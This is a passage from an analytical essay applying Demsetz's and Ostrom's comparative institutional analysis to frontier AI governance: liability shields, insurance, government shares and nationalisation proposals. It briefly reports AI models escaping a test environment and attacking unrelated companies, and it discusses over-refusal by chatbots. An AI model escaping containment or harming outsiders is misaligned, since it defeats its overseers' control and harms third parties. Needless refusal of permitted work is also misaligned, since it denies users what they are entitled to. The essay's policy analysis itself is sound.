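To stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body, Ball would have the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end protection for all its clients. If a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year, and suddenly losing protection would cost the developer $300 million, the developer is better off avoiding that body when the chance of revocation is above about 7% a year. This gives clients a reason to watch one another. But if most of the industry had joined one body, revoking its licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once, and the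 commission might be reluctant to do it.

Ball also makes a transaction-cost argument, citing Williamson. He expects private parties to define, monitor and enforce rules among themselves more cheaply than a government agency could, but he gives no estimate. His scheme also adds some transactions, including the commission's investigations and court cases about whether a developer was reckless. A developer and its certifier may reach agreement cheaply because nobody in their negotiation represents the people a misused model could harm. The saving is real only if the agreement protects those people as well as a slower process would.

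The comparison with government is also uneven because Ball's own proposal relies on a government commission. He criticises public regulators for capture, slow use of new technology and lack of money, noting that the office enforcing export controls on AI chips never got the funding it needed, even though both parties supported the controls. His commission would have the same problems, and it would need enough expertise to judge the private bodies. He also concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes managed to hire able staff.

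He does offer a milder version, in which full protection stops at a threshold such as $500 million of damage. Above that, a court might presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the victims would have to prove otherwise. That would preserve some of the threat of lawsuits for large harms that the developer could still afford to compensate, where liability has the most effect.

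### Insurers, auditors, buyers and investors

Some private parties can restrain a developer without needing a licence to do so. *AI Governance through Markets* covers four mechanisms: insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and due diligence (the checks investors make before they commit money). In each, the developer still decides, but the other party can charge more or withdraw.

Investors' interest in risk appears in a simple formula:

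RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

A project's risk-adjusted value (RAV) is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is its expected return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a careful launch has an expected return of 100 and a variation of 40, and a rushed one has 120 and 60. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values the careful launch at 80 and the rushed one at 90. With a λ of 1.5, the values are 40 and 30, so a more cautious investor would prefer the careful launch. If the rushed launch also does 50 units of harm to outsiders who can't claim compensation, these values stay the same, because the formula leaves out such harm unless somebody adds it.

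The paper gives an example of each mechanism working. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in risky areas, owners replaced their roofs. After its security was criticized during the pandemic, the video-call company Zoom hired outside firms to examine its security and strengthened its encryption. NASA's strict purchasing rules for the Apollo missions made suppliers more reliable. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, investors pressed BP to disclose more about its risks. These examples are weak evidence of how often the mechanisms work, because the paper doesn't count the cases in which insurers or investors missed a danger.

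BP's investors also had a strong reason to care, because the spill cost the company $65 billion and its market value fell by 55%. Ball's protection from lawsuits would remove some of that pressure in AI, because investors have little reason to ask about harms the company won't pay for. If a government adopted both ideas, they might weaken each other.

Frontier AI is also hard to insure because thousands of businesses build on the same few models, so one flaw could bring claims from all of them at once. Insurers could pass some of this risk on through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds pay out quickly, but only when the event matches their terms, and the payout may differ from the actual losses.

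All four mechanisms need comparable information, so the paper calls for standard disclosures, such as how much computing power a developer uses for safety work each quarter. Verifying these disclosures is again a problem, and the paper cites a catalogue of 43 questionable practices that make AI systems look better than they are. The paper doesn't claim that markets alone can protect society, and its proposals work better alongside a regulator than in place of one.

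### A public share in the company

A government can also take a small share of a developer. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks this is more likely in democracies than full nationalisation. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government 5% of the company, and India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support.

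Kalash recommends non-voting shares, held in a separate public fund. The returns could pay for public computing power, retraining or cash payments to citizens. The company might also gain, because giving up a small share may cost it less than hostile regulation. He warns that a government that profits from a developer may be reluctant to investigate it. He therefore wants the fund kept separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. He also wants the company to have no exemption from competition or liability law and no automatic rescue if it fails.

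How much a government shareholding adds to the state's conflict of interest depends on the interest the state already has. If a developer is worth $1 trillion and a new safety rule would cut its value by 4%, a state fund with 5% of the shares would lose $2 billion. But the federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, which gives it a larger interest in developers' success than the shares would. Owning shares probably makes that interest more visible, and a fund with its own managers would lobby for it. Comparing a state that owns shares with a disinterested one would again judge it against an ideal.

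A passive stake does very little for safety, however. The company keeps what Hart calls the residual control rights, so it still decides what to train and release, and the fund learns only what other shareholders learn. Voting shares could let the government stop a dangerous launch, but they could also let it influence what the model tells people, which Kalash wants to rule out. His proposal is a reasonable way to share profits, but it leaves open who should hold the risk.

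### What governments have adopted

The European Union has gone furthest among Western governments in combining private development with public power. Its AI Act makes developers of the most advanced general-purpose models assess and reduce the risks themselves. The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Hadfield and Clark object that the Act doesn't specify what level of risk is acceptable and leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. A developer could therefore follow the required procedures and still release a dangerous model, unless the Commission found the problem in its own tests.

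China has written more precise requirements. Some AI services there must register with the government and pass a security assessment. Under a standard that Hadfield and Clark describe, a developer must keep at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The rules also require models to uphold "core socialist values", so the same registration and tests that might catch a dangerous model also help the state control what people read, which Djankov and colleagues would count among the losses from dictatorship.

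The United States has relied more on presidential action. An October 2023 executive order required developers of certain powerful models to report their red-teaming results to the Commerce Department, but the new administration rescinded it in January 2025. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so courts cannot hold companies to it. Ball's scheme is also voluntary, but a developer that broke its rules would lose its protection from lawsuits. Companies may still hesitate to defy an accord with an administration that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such pressure depends on the president's priorities and may have little to do with whether a model is safe.

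## How recent arguments over government control of AI use the comparison

Most public arguments about who should control AI start from a fault in one custodian and recommend another. For several years people argued mainly about whether governments should regulate developers. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the American government take half the shares of the largest AI companies. Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people?* that President Trump, whose officials had been talking to developers about taking shares, said his economic views and Sanders's weren't far apart. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, says in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* that the debate over regulation is already becoming obsolete because people now argue over who should own AI.

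Demsetz and Williamson's work suggests checking whether each author in this debate examines both governments and firms, accounts for the drawbacks of moving control from one to the other, and assumes the same kind of people in both. An author who does none of this may still be right, but hasn't given readers a reason to think so.

### Zhang on AI regulators

*Nirvana AI Governance* (Zhang, 2025) names Demsetz's three fallacies and applies them to AI. Jiawei Zhang, a doctoral researcher in law at Berkeley and the Technical University of Munich, thinks all three are common in proposals to govern AI.

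He finds the "grass is always greener" fallacy in two arguments. People who want a human to check an AI system's decisions point to the machine's errors without asking how often the human would be wrong. People who want licensing or audits point to companies' pursuit of profit without showing that officials would manage the risks better. Officials may lack technical knowledge, gather information badly and react too slowly.

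Zhang's example of the "free lunch" fallacy is Article 4 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which lists the content that AI services must not produce. He reads it as a demand for zero risk, and says it makes chatbots refuse so often that ChatGPT would become "SorryGPT". As an example of the "people could be different" fallacy, he criticises a proposal to give language models a legal duty to tell the truth, because the models learn from people, who speak carelessly all the time. He also thinks some rules demand explanations of a machine's decisions that nobody could give for those of a human brain.

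His best argument is about human oversight. Suppose an AI system misreads 2 medical scans in every 100. A doctor who reviews its results corrects one of those errors but wrongly overrules the system on three other scans. Oversight has raised the number of errors from 2 to 4, and someone who looked only at the system's mistakes would miss this.

Some of Zhang's evidence is weaker. He cites Google's Gemini chatbot as an example of human intervention backfiring, because it produced pictures of a female pope and black Vikings after training meant to make it more accurate and inclusive. The people who intervened worked for Google, so the example counts against a company's self-regulation as much as against human judgement. In one footnote, he says an article called *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* found that people "are able to" oversee algorithms effectively,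 but judging by the title, he presumably meant "unable".

His criticism of China would be stronger if he had looked at how officials apply the rules. The testing standard that Hadfield and Clark describe also limits how often a model may refuse questions it should answer. The limit may have little effect in practice, but someone in the Chinese government had considered the drawbacks of excessive refusals.

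Zhang ends by saying that he disputes only the reasoning behind specific proposals, not their conclusions. This is the modest reading of Demsetz, so a licensing scheme could still be a good idea even if everything in the essay were true. Zhang asks policymakers to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each proposal against those of the status quo.

He doesn't do this himself. He names several weaknesses of governments, but the only weakness of companies he mentions is the profit motive that other people complain about. He describes officials as slow and badly informed, but says companies under enough market pressure make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously".

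### Whether the market reduces risks that users can't see

For his claims about regulators, Zhang cites Guha and colleagues, a general 1990 article on regulation by Cass Sunstein, and an article of his own. For his claims about companies, he cites his own article again and the first two chapters of *Competition Overdose* (2020), by Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi. In their subtitle, Stucke and Ezrachi blame "free market mythology" for turning citizens into "market servants", so the book is a surprising source for the claim that market forces make companies safer.

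The charge against regulators has better support because it rests partly on independent research into AI rules. But that research doesn't show that companies would do better, since Guha and colleagues assessed regulatory tools and didn't compare agencies with firms. Zhang makes that comparison in his own article, which argues that the market may be better than the government at regulating what chatbots say.

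Market discipline works most easily on what chatbots say, because users read the answers, notice some of the bad ones and can switch to a rival. Zhang first claims only that self-regulation sometimes works, especially when users can see the improvement and it matches what the public wants. In the next sentence, he drops that limit and says that companies reduce risk in general.

The limit matters a lot for frontier AI. Suppose a developer is considering two safety projects. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

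| Project | Cost | Harm prevented | Extra revenue from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Better containment of AI agents during tests | 10 | 100 | 2 |

The developer would gain 10 from the first project and lose 8 on the second, so it would fund only the first, although the second prevents more than three times as much harm. Fiercer competition wouldn't help, because it would make the developer try harder to please users, who still wouldn't know how well it contains its agents.

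The 2026 break-ins were of this kind. No customer could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face and switched to another developer beforehand. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, describes a second case. Anthropic disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment three times and attacked companies unconnected to the tests. It found this by checking its logs after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face break-in.

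A defender of Zhang could reply that developers also care about the opinions of large corporate customers and investors, who ask harder questions than ordinary users do. A developer can lose contracts when a break-in becomes public. Anthropic's decision to check its logs also suggests that an embarrassing incident at one company can make another more careful.

This reply is fair, but it works only after someone has disclosed the failure. A law requiring developers to report such incidents would give customers and investors more to react to, so some regulation would strengthen the market forces Zhang relies on. But even well-informed customers would have little reason to pay for the safety of outsiders.

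### Tabarrok and his critics

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok makes an argument close to Demsetz's without naming him. Tabarrok accepts that AI companies put the world at risk, but says this justifies government involvement only if there is reason to believe that governments would improve matters.

Tabarrok expects government control to slow down AI in general but to speed up the most dangerous uses relative to the rest. He argues that voters judge politicians by what happens in their own country before the next election, while nearly all the harm from a global catastrophe would fall abroad or after that election. Governments have already put short-term domestic interests first on public debt and climate change. They also want AI for war, propaganda and policing, and are unlikely to restrain themselves.

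At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that Altman may have meant the effect on jobs. Tabarrok adds that even successful campaigns can go wrong. In the 1970s, American environmentalists won laws that required agencies to study the environmental effects of projects. Tabarrok says the main law now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and so obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. Many AI safety proposals would similarly require permits.

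Tabarrok says much less about companies. He mentions that private developers create large externalities and may compete too fast, but he doesn't ask how much damage this would do if governments stayed out. A commenter called cousin_it noticed this gap and asked why anyone who distrusts governments for looking no further than the next election would trust firms that look no further than the next quarter.

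Tabarrok answered with the example of a retiring farmer, who has a reason to look after his soil even in his last season because the farm will sell for less if he exhausts it. Share prices give a company's owners a similar reason to care about the future, but a politician leaving office has no such asset to sell.

The example works for damage to the farm itself. If the farmer's pesticide poisons a river that supplies a town downstream, the buyer won't pay less for the farm unless the town can sue. A developer's share price likewise reflects the future harm its owners expect to pay for, which in a catastrophe would be a small part of the total. Tabarrok conceded in the same reply that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways.

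Another commenter asked how the absence of regulation would stop governments from working on AI. This is a stronger objection to Tabarrok's case, because armies can buy AI whether or not there is a licensing law. The Pentagon bought from both Anthropic and OpenAI while private companies controlled the models. Most of the harm from military AI would therefore occur whether governments or companies were in control, and Tabarrok can count against regulation only the harm it adds.

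He does better than Zhang on human nature, since he describes a government as thousands of people pursuing their own welfare and gives managers no better motives. He thinks the two groups differ in what they are paid or elected for. Seth Herd, who largely disagreed with the post, replied that officials have children and grandchildren too, and that most officials had never heard the detailed argument that AI could kill everyone. The same could be said of many managers and investors, so his reply doesn't favour either custodian.

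The replies consider the downsides of change more fully than the post does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, complained that Tabarrok had ignored what advocates of regulation actually say. They know that regulation often misfires, but they think a world without any would be "even more doomed". He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery. His argument compares two real options, and whether it succeeds depends on the odds.

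Richard Ngo was less optimistic about government control than its advocates. He said he had seen little writing on how a captured regulator might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He thought strict rules might lead to totalitarian government, or put AI development in the hands of officials who are worse than companies at making the systems safe. Kokotajlo shared some of this fear. He had lost faith in policies based on testing models and fixing their faults, partly because the biggest companies might capture those policies and escape any real restriction. At a minimum, he wanted developers to report publicly what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build a very powerful AI in secret. His most ambitious proposal would put all research on very powerful AI in a single United Nations project whose member countries vote on each large training run.

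Kokotajlo and Matthew Barnett, another commenter, then tried to estimate how many people would die because of a one-year pause. Before the pandemic, about 0.7% of the world's people died each year. If advanced AI could prevent those deaths, a year's delay would mean that about 0.7% of the people now alive would die. For someone who cares mainly about them, the pause would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. That means removing more than 7% of the risk if the chance of extinction is 10%, but only about 1% of it if the chance is 80%.

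Kokotajlo thought that a pause at the right moment would cut the chance of disaster by at least ten percentage points. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so he thought no policy could reduce it by that much, but he found it plausible that a pause could meet a lower threshold. They agreed on the downsides of a pause but not on its benefit, and a comparison of this kind usually can't establish more than that.

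The 0.7% figure is generous to AI because it assumes AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. It also leaves out Ngo's worry about tyranny. If enforcing the pause carried a 1 in 200 chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction, the threshold would rise to 1.2 percentage points.

### Thierer on government ownership

Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), attacks government ownership in particular. R Street is an American think tank that favours limited government. Thierer argues that every revolution in communications brings calls for central control, and that such control has historically harmed competition, innovation and free speech. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and share stakes and profit-sharing deals "soft", and he rejects both.

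Thierer argues that no one can know in advance which AI models and business plans will succeed, and that markets find out by letting many companies try and fail. If a government were part-owner, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and politics would influence their choices. This argument doesn't depend on officials being stupid or dishonest. A ministry can usually keep going after it backs the wrong idea, while a company loses money and may close.

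Thierer also thinks broad taxes or generally applicable regulations could deal with the concerns about AI without government ownership, so he is comparing ownership with other policies rather than with a market free of government intervention. Those policies would be cheaper to introduce, because the government wouldn't have to acquire a company or learn to run one.

However, Thierer's argument fits some of the proposals he criticises better than others. Under Kalash's plan for a small non-voting stake, officials would not choose any company's technical approach. The 50% stake that Sanders wants would come with votes and could lead to the interference that Thierer fears. Calling both plans nationalisation hides this difference. Kalash uses the word even more widely, to include subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already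 begun.

This kind of discovery is also less useful for safety, because customers never hear about the escapes that good containment prevents, and people can learn by trial and error only if they can recover from their errors.

### The nuclear analogy

In May 2026, two economists, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made the fullest case among these authors for nationalising parts of the AI industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, sets out their argument fairly before disagreeing with it.

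Baig and Annett worry first that somebody could use advanced AI to disrupt banks or power grids, or to design a deadly germ. They compare AI to nuclear technology, which states control because it can produce both electricity and bombs. Their second worry is that a handful of developers could turn their wealth into political power. They also think the public deserves a share of the profits, because it paid for much of the early research and produced the data that the models learn from.

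In *Kopi Time E178*, a DBS Economics & Strategy podcast about the response to their article, the two men also consider the state's side. Baig says they answer the objections that nationalisation is not feasible, that it would harm innovation and that government is the problem. They draw partly on the record of publicly owned strategic assets in the 20th century. That is the right kind of evidence, as long as it includes the state companies that failed.

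Some of their reasons for government ownership are weaker than others. Taxes could give the public its share of the profits without ownership. The worry about political power must also apply to the government. A government that took over several laboratories would end their shareholders' influence, but one institution would then control all the models as well as an army and a police force.

Both sides of the debate use the nuclear analogy. Daalder points out that governments don't let companies own nuclear weapons, yet let companies build a technology that Anthropic's chief executive compares to weaponisable nuclear material. Tabarrok sees nuclear history as a warning, because governments raced to build the most dangerous weapons ever made while obstructing civilian nuclear power, which could have done a lot of good.

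Neither account really compares governments with companies, because no company has ever controlled a nuclear arsenal. States multiplied the danger by building tens of thousands of warheads, but they have not used one in war since 1945. It is only a guess, though one most people would make, that competing companies would have done worse. Civilian reactors would provide better evidence, since private utilities run many American reactors and a state company runs France's, with inspectors watching both.

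Khanna objects to the analogy on other grounds. He argues that governments can fence off a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, but nobody can ring-fence AI, because it consists of code and knowledge that have already spread to universities, across borders and "into millions of laptops".

### Khanna's layers

Khanna's main reply is that "AI" is too broad to nationalise, and he divides the industry into layers. The top layer is the most capable models, where he accepts that the argument from catastrophic risk is strongest. Below it are chips, electricity and data centres, where the problem is mostly supply. Taiwan, for example, doesn't need to own the chipmaker TSMC to control what happens to the company's chips. The widest layer is the thousands of start-ups that build tools on other companies' models, where competition matters most and catastrophic risk hardly arises.

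This resembles Williamson's matching of each task to the organisation that suits it, and it means that danger in one layer does not justify control of all three. Khanna also considers some drawbacks of change. If Singapore's government dominated the AI industry, it would frighten off the foreign investors on whom the country's economy depends. Nationalised frontier laboratories might produce safer AI, but he thinks it would very likely arrive later and be less capable.

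He doesn't say how much safer or how much slower, so readers can't judge whether the trade-off is worthwhile. He may also be too generous to the state when he says that bureaucracies favour caution and accountability over rapid experiment. A government that nationalised a laboratory to stay ahead of a foreign rival might take risks that a private board would refuse.

Khanna's point about leaks also counts against his own proposals. In the version of the article printed by The Business Times, he recommends compulsory testing before high-risk systems go on the market, independent audits, mandatory reports of harm, and sandboxes where companies test new products under supervision and lighter rules. A powerful model that anybody can download from abroad would escape all of these as easily as it would escape the control of a state laboratory. Leaks therefore weaken the case for both custodians,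 and they favour Khanna's side only if he can show that nationalisation suffers more from them.

At the end of the article, Khanna says that the state must "hold the keys to the small number of systems capable of a meltdown". This is close to Baig and Annett's proposal to nationalise only parts of the industry. They still differ on whether a government can control those systems without owning the laboratory. On Hart's account of incomplete contracts, it can if legislators can specify in advance when the state may use that control. If nobody can foresee the important situations, the argument for ownership is stronger.

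### Ackerman's indictment and Altman's remark

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman begins with the companies' conduct. He describes a draft bill, promoted by Anthropic in October 2026, that would let regulators block a model if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause $1 billion of damage. He takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill up to 50 people. He also reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everybody within a decade at more than 10% but still works there.

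Ackerman's best point is that outsiders can't tell whether the developers are building something that could destroy humanity or exaggerating its power to attract investors before their shares go on sale. The developers are bad custodians in either case, because nobody can verify their claims.

To support state ownership, though, each of these charges has to be compared with what a state laboratory would do. A state laboratory would also need a threshold for stopping a release, and any threshold above zero accepts some risk. Its rules might be stricter than Anthropic's, but somebody would have to show that. If the government bought the company, most of its researchers would probably keep working on the same models, with the same fears. A government can also classify its research, so the public might learn less than it does now unless the legislature insisted on inspections.

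Altman heads a private laboratory, but according to Futurism he said in 2026 that it had long seemed to him that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman added that he didn't know, and that such a project didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory.

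Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI may be the wrong custodian deserves attention because it seems to go against his interests. But he gave no reasons for his comparison of government and company, so there is no argument to test. His interests may also be less simple than they look. He spoke during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman didn't want the government to take over the industry, at least for now, and that an agreement between OpenAI and the Pentagon might relieve the pressure on other developers.

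Futurism also quotes Alex Karp, the head of the defence contractor Palantir, as saying that developers who take away office jobs while refusing to help the military will cause their technology to be nationalised. If this political prediction is right, governments may take control of frontier AI for reasons that have little to do with who would handle its risks best.

### Doubts on the left, and public alternatives

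Some of the closest scrutiny of the state's faults has come from people who want more public control. *Don’t Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, warns that elites could keep control of AI under public ownership. Another Jacobin article, *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), describes the technology as a weapon for making labour cheaper and says that a new owner wouldn't change that. Similarly, in Coase's railway example, nationalisation left the rule about sparks unchanged.

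The left-wing think tank People's Policy Project (2026) compares the Sanders plan with existing partly state-owned firms, which are common around the world, including in Norwegian telecommunications. The plan would turn OpenAI, Anthropic and a company split off from Google's Gemini business into firms of this kind. A study of how such firms behave would be good evidence on whether politicians interfere in them, but weaker evidence on safety, because a telephone company's mistakes rarely threaten people in other countries.

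In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object to the plan, arguing that companies willing to give the government shares expect to gain more than they give up, through policies that protect the government's investment. They would rather tax AI companies' energy use and have governments build public AI. The American consumer group Public Knowledge had already proposed affordable AI systems under public control in its *2024 Public AI White Paper*.

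Building a public laboratory alongside the private ones avoids much of the disruption of taking over a company. But it doesn't make the private models safer, and a public laboratory working at the frontier would be one more organisation that could have an accident. The idea is more convincing as a way to widen access to AI than as a way to control its risks.

In August 2026, Schneier proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies only if investors lost faith in them, when they would presumably be cheap. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, pay would follow civil service scales, and employees who objected could leave.

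Altman's return to OpenAI showed how much a laboratory depends on its staff. A government that took over a laboratory and lost half of its researchers would own the models without the people who understand them best. How many would leave depends on who else is hiring. In a general collapse of the AI market, most of them might stay. If only OpenAI and Anthropic failed while Google kept recruiting, the state could pay for both laboratories and then lose researchers to Google, making it stronger.

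## Whether the method favours markets

Many people who cite Demsetz want less government. The Fraser Institute, the Cato Institute and Zhang all use his ideas mainly against public remedies, so it is reasonable to suspect that the method itself favours markets.

The method's basic rule is to pick the arrangement with the smallest total loss. This doesn't favour markets, because the rule would be the same if companies and governments swapped places in the calculation. Counting the losses from switching arrangements favours whatever already exists, but in a country with a state laboratory that would protect the laboratory. The analyst still has to choose which arrangements to list, how selfish to assume people are, what to count as a loss and what to rule out as impossible. Critics argue that economists often make these choices in the market's favour.

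### Demsetz on hunting land

Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, argued that societies create private property when the gain from making people bear the costs of their own actions exceeds the cost of arranging it. His main example was the native hunters around Quebec. In the early seventeenth century they hunted mostly for food, and nobody owned the hunting grounds. Each animal a hunter killed left fewer for the others, but the effect was too small to matter. European traders then made furs more valuable, and people hunted more. By the middle of the eighteenth century the hunters had fairly stable territories, which they marked by cutting their crests into trees. No such territories developed on the south-western plains, where animals wandered widely and were worth less to traders.

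Up to this point Demsetz had counted the costs of both private and communal ownership, since he explained the lack of private hunting land on the plains partly by the difficulty of keeping animals inside a boundary. The comparison became uneven when he turned to forms of ownership in general. He defined communal ownership as a right that every member of a community can exercise without interference. Everyone then hunts too much, because the others bear part of the cost. The members could agree to hunt less, but anyone who refused could go on hunting as much as he liked. Even if they all agreed, somebody would have to police the agreement, and future generations couldn't take part in the negotiations.

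In discussing private ownership, Demsetz simply assumed that somebody would "distribute private titles to land randomly". He did count the disputes that would remain, such as when one owner's dam lowers his neighbour's water, but he expected these to be easier to settle because only a few people would have to agree.

Cole found that Demsetz left out the cost of creating private plots. Somebody has to survey the land, settle rival claims and keep out people who used to hunt there. Banner (2002), in *Transitions between Property Regimes*, similarly notes that Demsetz didn't specify how such a change could take place, though it would probably be costly. Hunters who would refuse a limit on their catch might also refuse private plots. Demsetz let the state, the courts or the community's leaders create the plots, but he didn't ask whether the same leaders could impose a hunting limit instead.

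Leaving out the cost of dividing the land could change the result. Suppose that agreeing on a hunting limit and policing it would cost 50 units, while guarding private plots and settling the owners' disputes would cost 25. If dividing the land cost 15, private ownership would cost 40 in total and still be cheaper. If dividing it cost 40, private ownership would cost 65 and the hunting limit would be the better choice.

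Cole accepts that Demsetz may have been right about the merits of private ownership, but says Demsetz's analysis doesn't establish them. In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights II* (2002), Demsetz later argued that changes in how people exchange goods had generally, though not always, made capitalism more productive relative to collectivism. That argument is about how well the two systems run, and it still leaves out the cost of moving between them.

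In AI, the equivalent mistake would be to count the cost of introducing regulation but not the cost of abolishing it. Suppose a country already licenses developers, and the industry's influence over the agency has raised the total loss under licensing to 31 units. The loss with an unregulated firm would be 30, but closing the agency and rewriting contracts that depend on its licences would add 3. The country should keep licensing, because abolishing it would bring the total to 33. An analyst who added changeover costs only to new regulation would recommend abolishing licensing.

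### Arrangements that are neither private nor public

Demsetz's definition also left out many forms of shared ownership. Ostrom (2000), in *Private and Common Property Rights*, distinguishes open access, where nobody has the right to exclude anyone, from common property, where a defined group can exclude outsiders and make rules for its members. The communal land in Demsetz's argument is open to every member without limit, so he was comparing private property with shared ownership in its least organised form.

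Ostrom, a political scientist, describes Swiss villages where families owned their fields privately but shared the mountain pastures for centuries. Many villages let each family graze only as many cows as it could feed through the winter on hay from its own land. Sharing suited the pastures because the grass was thin and rain fell unevenly, so a family with one small plot could have a bad year while its neighbours did well. The same people used both kinds of ownership, which is good evidence that the better choice depends on the resource.

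Ostrom's evidence doesn't favour governments either. Studies of irrigation found that systems run by farmers were more productive than government systems, after allowing for other differences. Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India nationalised forests that villagers had managed, but the authorities lacked the money and staff to guard them, so in practice the forests became open to everyone. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), used studies of irrigation in Nepal and forests around the world to challenge the presumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users.

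Shared management can fail too. Ostrom finds that it works better when members trust one another, expect to stay for a long time, and can easily monitor one another and the state of the resource. It often breaks down when newcomers don't accept the rules, as when outside trawlers enter waters that local fishermen have divided among themselves.

For frontier AI, this adds a sixth possible custodian, an agreement among developers to limit what each does. The small number of developers would help. Oil producers who drew on the same field found it hard to agree on joint production when there were more than four of them, although as many as 750 water users in southern California agreed on limits with a court ready to intervene. Oil producers reached agreement most easily at the start, before any of them knew how strong its claim was. Developers might likewise find it easier to agree before one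 of them has a clear lead.

The other conditions are less favourable. A developer can't watch a rival's internal tests as easily as a farmer can count his neighbour's cows, and a new developer abroad could ignore the agreement. Villagers who overgraze a pasture lose their own grass, but most of the people a dangerous model might harm would have no part in an agreement between developers, so the developers might agree to test less, which would save them all money. An agreement would therefore need some public authority behind it, as the Californian one did.

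### Selfish officials and selfish managers

Public choice theory assumes that people in politics mostly pursue their own interests, as economists usually assume of buyers and sellers. According to *The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics* (Bennett, 2020), the theory's supporters see politics as a struggle over wealth that leaves society poorer, and trade as an exchange that benefits both sides.

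Another common argument is about voters. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains little from studying the issues, a situation economists call rational ignorance. A shopper who buys a bad refrigerator has to live with it, so they have a reason to choose carefully.

For frontier AI, much of the difference between voters and shoppers disappears. A customer has almost no reason to find out how well a developer contains its agents during tests. Cancelling her subscription is no more likely to change those tests than changing her vote is to change government policy. Someone with ten shares in the company is in much the same position.

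The economist Geoffrey Brennan, whom Bennett cites, argued that having so little influence also leads people to vote for the public good. Suppose a safety rule would cost a voter $100 a year in higher prices and mostly protect strangers. If her vote has one chance in a million of deciding the matter, supporting the rule costs her a hundredth of a cent on average. Choosing a safer chatbot that is $100 more expensive would cost her the full amount. Someone who cares a little about strangers might therefore vote for safety without being willing to buy it. People can vote for a prejudice at the same low cost, though, so the effect favours public authority only when voters mean well.

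The assumption of selfishness fits some public agencies better than others. Ostrom expects both rulers and entrepreneurs to seek special advantages, but she attributes the failures in the nationalised forests to a lack of money and guards, which more honest officials wouldn't have fixed. The Swiss villagers she studied had a reason to overgraze the pastures, but the rules restrained them. An agency's pay, staffing and penalties are probably a better guide to how its officials will behave than a general theory of human nature.

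In *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets*, Pennington (2017) defends markets but accepts that a comparison must treat both sides alike. He says it is not enough to show that ignorance and selfishness damage one system "while assuming away or downplaying the same problems" in another. The next table uses invented losses to show why this matters.

| People in charge | Company's loss | State laboratory's loss |
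|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 30 | 33 |
| Conscientious | 18 | 20 |

If the same kind of people run both, the company does better by 2 or 3 units. A conscientious company does better than a self-interested laboratory by 15 units, and a conscientious laboratory does better than a self-interested company by 10. Most of the difference in the last two comparisons comes from assuming that different kinds of people run the two organisations. The two jobs may attract different people, but anyone who relies on that needs evidence for it.

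### Who bears the loss and who agreed to it

Adding up everyone's gains and losses gives a loss to a shareholder the same weight as an equal loss to a stranger who never used the model. In the earlier comparison of custodians, total losses were 30 units under the unregulated firm and 31 under the licensed firm, including the cost of introducing licensing. The 30 units were all expected harm from a catastrophe, which would fall almost entirely on outsiders. Under licensing, outsiders would bear about 22 units, from catastrophe and capture. Developers, customers and taxpayers would bear the other 9, from compliance and the changeover.

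Total losses are 1 unit lower under the unregulated firm than under licensing. The two are equal if each unit lost by outsiders counts for an eighth more than a unit lost by people with some say in the arrangement, and licensing is better at any greater weight. An analyst who reports only the totals is therefore making an unstated judgment about fairness, that both groups' losses count equally.

Some economists would include fairness in the calculation. Cole cites the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argue that people have a taste for fairness, which analysts can count as part of welfare like any other preference. But this counts unfairness only to the extent that people mind it. Someone who has never heard of a dangerous model can't mind being exposed to it, so the calculation would include no unfairness to her.

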